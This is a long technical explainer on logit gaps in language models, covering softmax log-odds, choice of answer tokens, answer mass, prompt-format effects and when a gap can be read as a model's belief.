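# Logit gaps as evidence of what a language model believes: how to measure them and when to trust them

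## What a logit gap is and why it is read as belief

A logit gap is the difference between the scores that a language model gives to two possible next words, such as "Yes" and "No". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks work internally, use the gap to measure how strongly a model favors one answer over another. Many of them now also read it as the strength of a belief. If a model scores "Yes" far above "No" after a factual question, they say it believes the answer is yes, and if a change to the model narrows the gap, they say the belief has weakened. The gap is simple to calculate exactly, but reading it as belief requires further assumptions, which can be false even when the calculation is correct.

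### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text before predicting the next one. *Stream of Belief* (2026) writes the prediction step as $p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ is the matrix.

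Softmax takes the exponential of every logit and divides each by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a token $a$ with logit $z_a$,

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The probability of "Yes" therefore depends on all the other logits, and it falls if the model raises its score for "Perhaps". The ratio of two probabilities has no such dependence, because both have the same denominator and it cancels:

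$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

The logit gap between two tokens equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, called the log-odds, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Because the logarithm is natural, the gap is measured in nats.

A single logit has no fixed zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. A logit of 12 for "Yes" therefore means nothing without the logit for "No". The gap between two logits equals the difference in their log-probabilities only if both come from the same position in the same run. For answers several tokens long, researchers have to add up each token's log-probability, and the difference between two such sums is not a single logit gap.

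*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average gap of 3.55 between a correct and an incorrect name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. (Strictly, 35 is the geometric mean of the probability ratios, because the gap is an average of their logarithms.) A gap $g$ is often easier to picture as a two-way probability, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is the probability one token would have if the other were its only competitor.

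| Logit gap | Times as likely as the other token | Two-way probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% |

Negative gaps give the complementary probabilities, so a gap of −1 gives 26.9%. The top rows matter most for what follows. A near tie is a logit gap so close to zero that noise or a small disturbance could reverse its sign. There is no fixed threshold, because how close is close enough depends on the size of the disturbance. Suppose the gap between "Yes" and "No" is 0.1 and something lowers it by 0.2. The two-way probability of "Yes" falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but a model that always outputs its top-scoring token now answers "No". Lowering a gap of 4 by the same amount leaves "Yes" at 97.8%, and the answer doesn't change. Someone who saw only the answers would report a reversal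 in the first case and no effect in the second, even though the gap fell by the same amount in both.

### How interventions shift the gap

Most papers that use the gap are about what changes it. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the logits), weights or context. Researchers measure the gap on an item before and after the intervention. An item is one statement or question, and different wordings of it count as the same item. The gap before the intervention is the baseline gap, and the difference between the two measurements is the shift.

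Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the overwritten activations carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this layer by layer shows which layers carry that information.

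Steering adds a vector to the model's activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replace a hidden representation $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is a direction and $m$ sets the strength. A common way to find $d$ is to average the activations separately over two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The researcher can then raise $m$ step by step and measure how the gap changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports some of its steering effects this way, as the change in an answer margin in nats.

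Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen text, so the shift compares two versions of one model. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents describing a habit they wanted the models to adopt, then checked for side effects with prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". Their belief score is the normalised probability of "real" against "fictional", averaged over several phrasings. For Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B's score rose from 3% before training to 53% after the researchers fine-tuned the finished chat model directly. If each score came from a single wording, the gaps would be about −3.5 and +0.1. The shift is very large, but it leaves the two words almost equally probable, so "the model came to believe that Tyrell Corporation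 exists" would be a poor description of the result.

A change in the gap also doesn't show which logit moved. The gap between "Yes" and "No" grows by 1 if the "Yes" logit rises by 1 or the "No" logit falls by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of whichever answer was ahead.

### From names in a sentence to beliefs

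Interpretability researchers first used the metric on a task unrelated to belief. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, supplies the missing last word in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They wanted to find the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that produce this answer, and needed a number that would drop when they disabled a part that mattered. They used the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that makes names in general more likely at this point raises both logits and cancels out, so the difference reflects the model's preference for one name over the other.

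The gap also suited this work because researchers can calculate how many nats each part of such a model contributes to it. Each part adds to the hidden state, and the gap is a linear function of that state, apart from a normalising step. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean gap of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, but the correct name's mean probability was only 49%. A gap of 3.56 gives the correct name a probability of about 97% when only the two names are compared, so nearly half of the model's probability must have gone to tokens that were neither name. This isn't a problem for finding a circuit that chooses between names, but it matters a good deal when someone uses the gap to predict what the model would say.

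Later papers applied the same formula to different tokens. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, credited the metric to Wang and colleagues and used it to compare "Positive" and "Negative" after a film review, so the tokens now expressed a judgment about a text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used tokens that expressed a judgment about whether a statement was true. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models a prompt such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", patched in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". In a later experiment, they added a "truth direction" to the activations and scored the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE"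 as confidently as it labels true ones. On statements about Spanish vocabulary, their best direction in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write that the logit difference "measures to what extent the model knows the correct answer". In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) define belief as a learned preference between competing factual alternatives and measure it as a difference of log-likelihoods. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on texts that repeated false claims and tracked the gap between the first tokens of the true and false answers. The mean gap reached about −7.3 at the last layer when all the training statements were false, but stayed around +3 to +4 in the late layers when one in ten was false. Other recent work applies the metric beyond a model's factual beliefs. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses it for a model's moral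 judgments, with "Acceptable" and "Yes" on one side and "Unacceptable" and "No" on the other. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compares the tokens for two locations in a story to see whether a model follows a character's false belief, so the belief in question is the character's, not the model's.

Log-odds do have a real connection with belief, and it comes from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $c$, its negation $c'$ and evidence $x$,

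$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

A rational believer updates on evidence by adding a term for that evidence to its prior log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues modelled language-model behaviour as this kind of sum, in which examples in the prompt contribute evidence and steering shifts the prior by an amount that does not depend on the prompt. Their model's predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured answer probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions. This match with Bayesian updating is probably the best reason to take the belief reading seriously.

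But the hypothesis $c$ in that study is a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and the questions ask whether a statement is something the model would say. For half of the statements, the persona's answer is "No". A high score for "Yes" is therefore evidence about which character the model is playing, but little evidence about whether it holds any statement true. More generally, the softmax identity applies to any pair of tokens, including "Mary" and "John" as well as "Yes" and "No". Reading the log-odds of the word "Yes" as the log-odds of a proposition requires a further assumption, which the identity does not imply, that the model's probability for "Yes" rises and falls with how likely it takes the proposition to be.

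### Token preference, answer tendency and belief

One logit gap may thus be used to support three different claims. The weakest is a token preference, which means that the model scores one token above another after one exact text. A logit gap establishes this directly if it is larger than the noise in the computation.

A model's answer tendency is how it tends to answer a question asked in more than one wording, with its whole vocabulary available. The logit gap is evidence of this tendency, but the two can differ. Churina and colleagues sorted freely generated answers into correct, false and ambiguous. Typically 25–35% were ambiguous, mostly because the output matched neither candidate. Their log-likelihood measure still assigns every item to the true or the false side, because a gap always has a sign, even when the model would have given some other answer.

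Belief involves more than a preference between tokens. If a model believes that Paris is in France, we would expect it to answer any question that depends on where Paris is accordingly, and to reject "Paris is not in France" as well as accept "Paris is in France". Marks and Tegmark found a case where a model clearly prefers a token that makes the sentence false. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranked "France" as the most probable country. The logit gap between "France" and, say, "Spain" is therefore positive, and anyone who read it as belief in the completed sentence would conclude that the model thinks Paris is outside France.

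A more mundane explanation is that "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, and the model's next-token scores reflect that association despite the "not". Across Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, the probability the model assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. The model still seems to have the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and found that probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth diverge. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better. They conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is, though they acknowledge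 that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Asking for a verdict, "TRUE" or "FALSE", avoids the problem with the Paris sentence, because the association between city and country no longer determines the token. But a gap of zero is still not the natural dividing line between true and false. When Marks and Tegmark used such prompts to classify statements, they gained a few percentage points of accuracy by moving the threshold until the model labelled half of the statements true. The verdict words evidently carry some bias of their own, and interventions can add to it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that steering can push a model towards "yes" regardless of the question. The blog post *Introspection or confusion?*, which calls the Yes–No gap the model's "belief", reports the effect even for "1+1=3".

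Churina and colleagues define belief as the preference between two answers, so under their definition the logit gap measures belief by stipulation. But the definition doesn't establish whether that preference holds across question formats. Before the false training, one of their models answered "puck" in every format when asked what hockey players hit back and forth. Afterwards, it answered "ball" to the direct question and in the true/false version, but when the prompt demanded a bare yes or no, it often produced verbose or malformed text instead. Measuring the gap between "Yes" and "No" would still have produced a number in those cases.

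## Choosing the answer tokens and the wording of the question

Before computing a logit gap, a researcher must decide which tokens count as "Yes" and which as "No", how much of each answer to score, and how to word the question. When the gap is close to zero, any of these decisions can change its sign.

### Which tokens count as "Yes"

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Yes" and "Yes" are separate vocabulary entries with separate logits, as are "yes" and "YES". For example, after a question that ends with "Answer:", a model might give " Yes" a probability of 3%, "Yes" 1%, " No" 3.5% and "No" 0.2%. " No" is then more likely than " Yes", but the two forms of yes total 4% while the two forms of no total 3.7%.

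| Token list | "Yes" side | "No" side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with a leading space | 3% | 3.5% | −0.15 |
| Forms without a leading space | 1% | 0.2% | +1.61 |
| Most probable form of each answer | 3% | 3.5% | −0.15 |
| Sum of both forms | 4% | 3.7% | +0.08 |

Every row uses the same model and question, but one researcher would report a slight lean towards "No", another a slight lean towards "Yes", and a third would find "Yes" five times as likely. If the model also gave lower-case "no" a probability of 0.4% and someone added it to the list, the summed gap would drop below zero again, to −0.02.

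Summing makes sense when the researcher wants to know whether the answer is yes and doesn't care how the model spells it. For a list $A$ of "Yes" forms and a list $B$ of "No" forms, the gap becomes

$$g = \log\sum_{a \in A} p_a - \log\sum_{b \in B} p_b = \log\sum_{a \in A} e^{z_a} - \log\sum_{b \in B} e^{z_b}$$

Tokens outside both lists still have no effect on the summed gap, but the gap is no longer a linear function of the hidden state, so researchers can't split it exactly into contributions from parts of the network. That is a good reason to use a single pair when tracing a circuit. Averaging the logits of the variants would keep the gap linear, but it would give rare spellings as much weight as common ones. In the example, averaging gives a gap of +0.73, almost entirely because "No" without a space is so improbable.

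*RAMP* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, compares using the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" with using the highest logit among each answer's spellings. Taking the maximum protects against choosing a spelling the model rarely uses, but it ignores the probability of the other spellings.

Summing works well when nearly all the probability falls on the lists. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models rated patients' risk as "HIGH" or "LOW". The researchers summed the probabilities of six forms of each word (three capitalisations, each with and without a leading space). The two lists together held at least 99.9% of the probability on average for every model, and never less than 98%.

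The list of answer tokens can also differ between models. For the verdicts "True" and "False", *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) keeps only spellings that a model's tokenizer encodes as one token, because a longer spelling has no single logit, and records which ones remain. Such a filter can leave more spellings for one verdict than for the other, which biases the gap regardless of the question.

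The moral-judgment study *Rule vs. Consequence* sums four forms on each side: "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" against "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". None has a leading space. That suits a chat format, where the reply starts on a new line, but after a prompt ending in "Answer:" the spaced forms would probably carry most of the probability. The probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark items, which the paper takes as a sign of nearly binary output. Confident "Unacceptable" answers would produce this figure, but so would putting most of the probability on tokens outside the lists. The paper doesn't report the total probability on the eight tokens, which would distinguish the two cases.

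Moving a single space from the prompt to the answer token can change a model's measured accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions whose prompts ended in "Answer:". One version put the space in the prompt and scored the bare option letter, while the other scored the space and letter as one token. The second version raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 63.9% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and that of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 points on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a plausible continuation. It also changed which model came first on MMLU. A likely reason is that prompts ending in a bare space are unusual input for these models, because the space is normally part of the next word's token.

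### Scoring the first token or the whole answer

Many answers are longer than one token. In their study of false training material, Churina and colleagues ask when the First World War ended and compare "1918" with "1922". If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both answers begin with "1", so their first-token gap is zero whatever the model has learned. Churina and colleagues use whole answers for their main measure and first tokens for the layer-by-layer analysis, and report that the two agree for their few multi-token answers.

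*JET* (2026) scores each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in its full text, instead of scoring an option letter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) applies the same rule to two-digit numbers, multiplying the probability of "2" by that of "3" after "2" to get the probability of "23". It counts "2" as a complete answer only if the next token ends the reply, because the probability of "2" as the first token also includes replies such as "20" and "23".

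Whole-answer scores depend on length because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A three-token answer at 80% per token has a probability of 51%, so it scores 0.16 nats lower than a one-token answer at 60%. If the researcher divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, the longer answer scores 0.29 nats per token higher. Neither rule works best on every task. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found that averaging over tokens raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered it on an easy set of school science questions from 73.5% to 67.0%.

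Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability, which is the problem that paper's title refers to. If a model is asked what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, it may put much of its probability on "bathtub". That leaves little for the listed option "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3 with the phrase "The bar closed because". It gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the first some 55 times as likely, though both are sensible reasons for a bar to close. The researchers then measured the log-probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, so that the model was always scoring the same string, and got about −12 for both.

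Yes/no questions also have this problem, though to a lesser degree. "Yeah", "Correct" and "Definitely" all mean yes, and no list will contain every such word.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

Even when the lists are good and the answers are short, the first token may not be the answer, because a model can begin with "Sure" or decline to choose. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Six chat models were given 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options shuffled. For each reply, the researchers compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in writing. They extracted the written choices with a classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies.

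The first-token answer and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained some of this, but far from all of it. On MMLU, the smaller model's two answers disagreed 51.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer but 34.9% by first token. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for all but one model. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt, except in the one model whose first tokens matched its text, where the two methods were about equally robust.

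These models were from 2023 and early 2024. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight somewhat newer models and found the same problem, including replies in which "A" was just the first word of "A possible answer could be C". Their remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and scores the token that comes next.

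Averaged over 14 benchmarks, prefilling raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 25.9 points, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B gained the most. Its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, but an ordinary instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2%, so the low score mostly reflected the format rather than missing knowledge. But on the easy science questions, an instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%. Prefilling can also lower scores, and Gemma-7B lost 13 points on a set of moral dilemmas.

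Prefilling also changes what the gap measures. A model that would have refused now has to continue an answer that has already been started, so the gap shows which option it favors when it has to pick one.

The problem is greater still for models that reason before answering. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 4 31B had to begin its answers to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn. In the base model, trained only to predict text, the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% with the most probable opening to 55.3% with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opening but was almost equally accurate with any of the others, so its huge first-token gap is almost no help in predicting whether the final answer will be right. Researchers who want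 a yes/no gap from such a model have to measure it where the verdict appears, and that verdict depends on the reasoning before it.

### What low answer mass means

Answer mass is the total probability the model puts on the answer tokens being compared. In the invented example it is 7.7%, and the other 92.3% is on tokens outside the comparison. Researchers disagree about how much a low answer mass matters.

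One view is that the gap carries information anyway, as it did in the search for GPT-2's name circuit. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) provide some support in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, with evidence that a model can rank answers well while rarely producing them. They varied the prompt format for six models on three benchmarks and measured both answer mass and accuracy. For two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, the formats with the lowest answer mass tended to give the best accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on MMLU.

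The opposing view is that such a gap compares answers the model would not give. The reasons to worry include the Llama 2 mismatches and Holtzman and colleagues' point that softmax probabilities are poorly calibrated for improbable tokens. The correlation between mass and accuracy on MMLU was close to +1 for FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 text-davinci-003, the two strongest models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested and the most similar to today's chat models.

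Both views seem right about different claims. Low mass on the answer tokens doesn't refute a token preference, but a researcher who wants to infer an answer tendency has to examine the other 92.3% of the probability. It might belong to replies that begin "Based on the text, yes" or "It depends". The gap would be the same in both cases, so the researcher would have to read the written answers to tell them apart. An intervention can also change the mass itself. If the mass falls from 95% to 8% while the gap stays the same, the model has stopped answering the question, but a plot of the gap would show no effect.

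Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues also worked out when competing wordings cannot matter. If $M$ is the answer mass and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two answers, no redistribution of the remaining probability can change the winner when

$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

With only two answers, $M = p_1 + p_2$ and the condition reduces to $p_1 > 0.5$. An answer with more than half of the total probability remains the more probable one even if every unlisted token is a synonym of the other answer. In the invented example, the left side of the original condition is 0.923 and the right side is 0.003.

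Listing the options in the prompt is the easiest way to raise the probability mass on them. On MMLU, with no worked examples, listing the options without the question raised the average mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised the mass by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. High mass shows that the model is following the answer format, which it can do even when it can't answer the question correctly.

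Commercial interfaces often return only the few most probable tokens, which makes both mass and gap harder to obtain. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* flags any condition in which valid answers cover less than 90% of the probability within the top five tokens, and excludes it from analyses that need the full distribution. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20 tokens and gives each missing option an equal share of the remaining probability, up to the probability of the least probable option returned. This is reasonable for estimating survey proportions but risky for gaps. Suppose option A has 90%, option B is missing, and 2% of the probability is unaccounted for. The rule assigns B the full 2%, so the estimated gap is 3.8. If B's true probability is one in a million, the true gap is 13.7.

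### Option letters, order and format

When the options have letters, the model must find the right answer and match it to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated these abilities with a very easy task. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors. Every model tested could write "yellow" when there were no letters, but some failed to choose the letter for yellow.

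They gave each item in 12 versions, placing the correct answer in each of four positions with each of three label sets: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. With Q/Z/R/X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes first gave high internal scores to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct label set only in late layers. A logit gap between letters therefore reflects the model's tendency to favor certain letters as well as its preference between answers.

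An example in the prompt can bias the model's first token toward the example's answer. When Wang, Ma and colleagues included a dummy question followed by "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose C as its first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

Swapping the options removes the simplest kind of bias. *RAMP* has one prompt with "A. yes" and "B. no" and another with the labels reversed, and computes yes minus no in both. Suppose the model's preference for yes contributes $s$ to the gap, and its preference for option A contributes $b$. Then the two measurements are

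$$m_+ = s + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_- = s - b$$

so their average is $s$ and half their difference is $b$. If the first prompt gives +1.2 and the reversed one −0.8, the preference for yes is only 0.2 and the bias towards option A is 1.0. Someone who had run only the first prompt would have overstated the preference sixfold. The calculation assumes that the two effects add and that reversing the options doesn't alter the preference itself. It also can't tell a liking for the letter A from a liking for whatever comes first, because the letter and the position move together. Separating those takes other symbols, as in the 12-version design.

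The rest of the prompt also matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, *Mind the Gap* reports that replacing letters with numbers, or reordering the options, changed average MMLU accuracy by less than one point in most versions. Putting the choices before the question lowered it by about 16 points, far more than the space did. Average accuracy can also stay stable while results on many individual items change, which matters here because a logit gap is measured on a single item.

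Older models varied more. Holtzman and colleagues classified film reviews with 15 prompt templates, and the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) examines log-probabilities directly and reports that when the wording changed, those of correct and incorrect options moved by similar amounts, while those of other tokens moved much less. If both options move by 0.5 nats, the gap stays the same when they move in the same direction and changes by 1 nat when they move in opposite directions.

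### Correcting for a preference that was already there

A model may favor one answer word whatever the question. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which models judged whether a category applied to a text. The models consistently assigned "No" a higher probability than "Yes", even when the category seemed to fit.

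The usual correction estimates this preference with a content-free prompt, which keeps the template but replaces the question with something like "N/A". The corrected gap is

$$g_{\text{corrected}} = g(\text{question}) - g(\text{content-free prompt})$$

If the gap is −0.15 for the question and −0.60 for the content-free prompt, the corrected gap is +0.45. "No" is still more likely than "Yes" after the question, but by less than after the content-free prompt.

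When there are two answers, the method of Holtzman and colleagues amounts to the same subtraction. It divides each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "because" for questions about causes. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, and it was the best or joint best method on 62.5% of the datasets. It did little to reduce sensitivity to wording. Over the 15 film-review templates, the standard deviation fell only from 15.7 to 14.0 points.

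It also failed on yes/no questions, which matter most here. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the correction lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 58.5% to 53.5%. Given only the neutral phrase, with no passage or question, two of the four model sizes scored 62.2% and the other two scored 37.8%. These figures add up to 100%, as we would expect if the phrase led two of the models to favor one answer and the other two to favor the opposite. A correction based on such an arbitrary preference can easily add error.

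Newer models may need the correction less. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that it helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered the accuracy of their strongest models. They also note that an earlier version of the correction, which used the bare prompt "A:", helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

A more basic problem is that no prompt is free of content. "No" is a fairly sensible reply to "N/A", and a model that gives it may not prefer "No" when it has a real question to answer. The subtraction assumes that the preference is constant across items, so it is worth checking that several neutral prompts give about the same value. When the researcher is measuring a shift in the gap, the correction often makes no difference, because the same constant is subtracted before and after the intervention and cancels. If the researcher measures the neutral prompt again under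 the intervention, the correction no longer cancels, and the neutral prompt serves as a kind of control question.

### A procedure

1. Let the model write full answers to a sample of items, and look at its most probable next tokens. Build the token lists from what appears there, with matching forms on both sides, and fix them before measuring any intervention. Save the lists for each tokenizer. If most replies begin with something else, change the prompt or prefill the reply, and report having done so.
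2. Write several wordings of each item, including at least one that avoids "Yes" and "No", such as "True" and "False". They remain one item, and their spread is a source of variance that the statistical test has to handle.
3. Swap the options wherever the prompt lists them. For yes/no questions, add a negated form. If "Is this statement true?" gives a gap of +0.9 and "Is this statement false?" gives +0.5, half the difference, +0.2, is the lean towards the statement, and the average, +0.7, is a tendency to say yes. (Whether a model handles negation consistently is also a test of belief, which comes later.)
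4. Report the gap and the answer mass for every wording, before and after the intervention, along with how often the written answer agrees with the sign of the gap.
5. Recompute the gap with another reasonable token list. If the sign changes, call the item a near tie and don't count it as a "Yes" or a "No".

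## Choosing between logits, probabilities and changed answers

Suppose an intervention lowers a model's probability of "Yes" from 55% to 30% and its probability of "No" from 40% to 10%. The logit gap between "Yes" and "No" rises from 0.32 to 1.10, even though the probability of "Yes" has fallen by 25 points. Whether the top answer has changed depends on how the other 60% is distributed. If another token holds 35%, it is now the top answer, but if the 60% is spread thinly over many tokens, "Yes" is still on top. A researcher could therefore correctly calculate all three measures and report a stronger belief based on the logit gap, a weaker one based on the probability, or, if "Yes" is still on top, no change based on the top answer.

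### One shift on four scales

Papers report the effect of an intervention as the change in the logit gap, the change in one answer's log-probability, the change in its probability, or the share of items on which the answer changes. All four are computed from the same logits, but a given shift in the gap can look large on one of the other scales and tiny on another.

The slope of the two-way probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is

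$$\frac{dp}{dg} = \frac{e^{-g}}{(1+e^{-g})^2} = p(1-p)$$

so a small change $\delta$ in the gap moves $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tie and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Adding 0.5 to the gap moves $p$ from 50% to 62.2%, but if $p$ starts at 0.67%, the same addition only brings it to 1.10%. In both cases the odds of "Yes" against "No" have grown by the same factor, $e^{0.5}$ or about 1.65. (The rule is an approximation. It predicts rises of 12.5 and 0.33 points, and the true ones are 12.2 and 0.43.)

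For the log-probability, dividing the slope by $p$ leaves $1-p$. An improbable answer therefore gains almost the whole shift in log-probability, while a nearly certain one gains almost nothing. The gap rises by 0.5 in every row of this table:

| Gap before and after | Two-way probability of "Yes" | Change in its logarithm | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4.5 | 0.67% to 1.10% | +0.50 | stays "No" |
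| −0.3 to +0.2 | 42.6% to 55.0% | +0.26 | changes to "Yes" |
| +0.3 to +0.8 | 57.4% to 69.0% | +0.18 | stays "Yes" |
| +5 to +5.5 | 99.33% to 99.59% | +0.003 | stays "Yes" |

The second and third rows show nearly the same change in probability, but only one counts as a flip. The share of flipped answers depends on the choice of items as well as on the intervention. An intervention that lowers every gap by 0.2 flips 30 answers out of 100 if 30 baseline gaps lie between 0 and 0.2, and none if no gaps lie in that range. Probabilities have a related problem, because a control question that starts near 0% or 100% can hardly move, which matters in the later dispute over injected thoughts.

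Unlike two-way probabilities, ordinary probabilities also depend on the answer mass $M$. The difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" is $M(2p-1)$. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports this difference alongside the logit difference, partly because tokens outside the pair may absorb much of the probability. With an answer mass of 7.7%, as in the previous section's invented example, moving $p$ from 50% to 62.2% changes the difference by only 1.9 percentage points. This fairly reflects how little the model's likely output has changed, but it understates how much more likely "Yes" has become relative to "No".

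### Why interpretability researchers prefer logits

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the gap is a natural unit because a component of the model can easily raise it by a fixed amount, but can't do the same for the probability. If "John" is the repeated name in a sentence, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the gap between "Mary" and "John", whatever the other components contribute. Adding 2 to a token's logit, however, may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

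Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, make a similar case for log-odds. They told Llama 2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully without using a certain word, which was sometimes the right answer. To measure how strongly this suppressed the right answer, they needed a scale that works at the extremes. Raising a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to its logit with all other logits fixed. Its probability grows by less than one point and its log-probability by 0.01 nats, so both measures nearly hide a large internal change. The log-odds of the token against everything else grow by exactly 9.22, because

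$$\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{v \neq a} e^{z_v}}$$

and adding $c$ to $z_a$ multiplies the top by $e^c$ and leaves the bottom alone.

These log-odds compare one token with the rest of the vocabulary, whereas the logit gap compares it with one other token, so the two values can differ widely. In the name task from the first section, GPT-2 small's mean gap was 3.56, but its mean probability of 49% for the correct name corresponds to log-odds of about zero.

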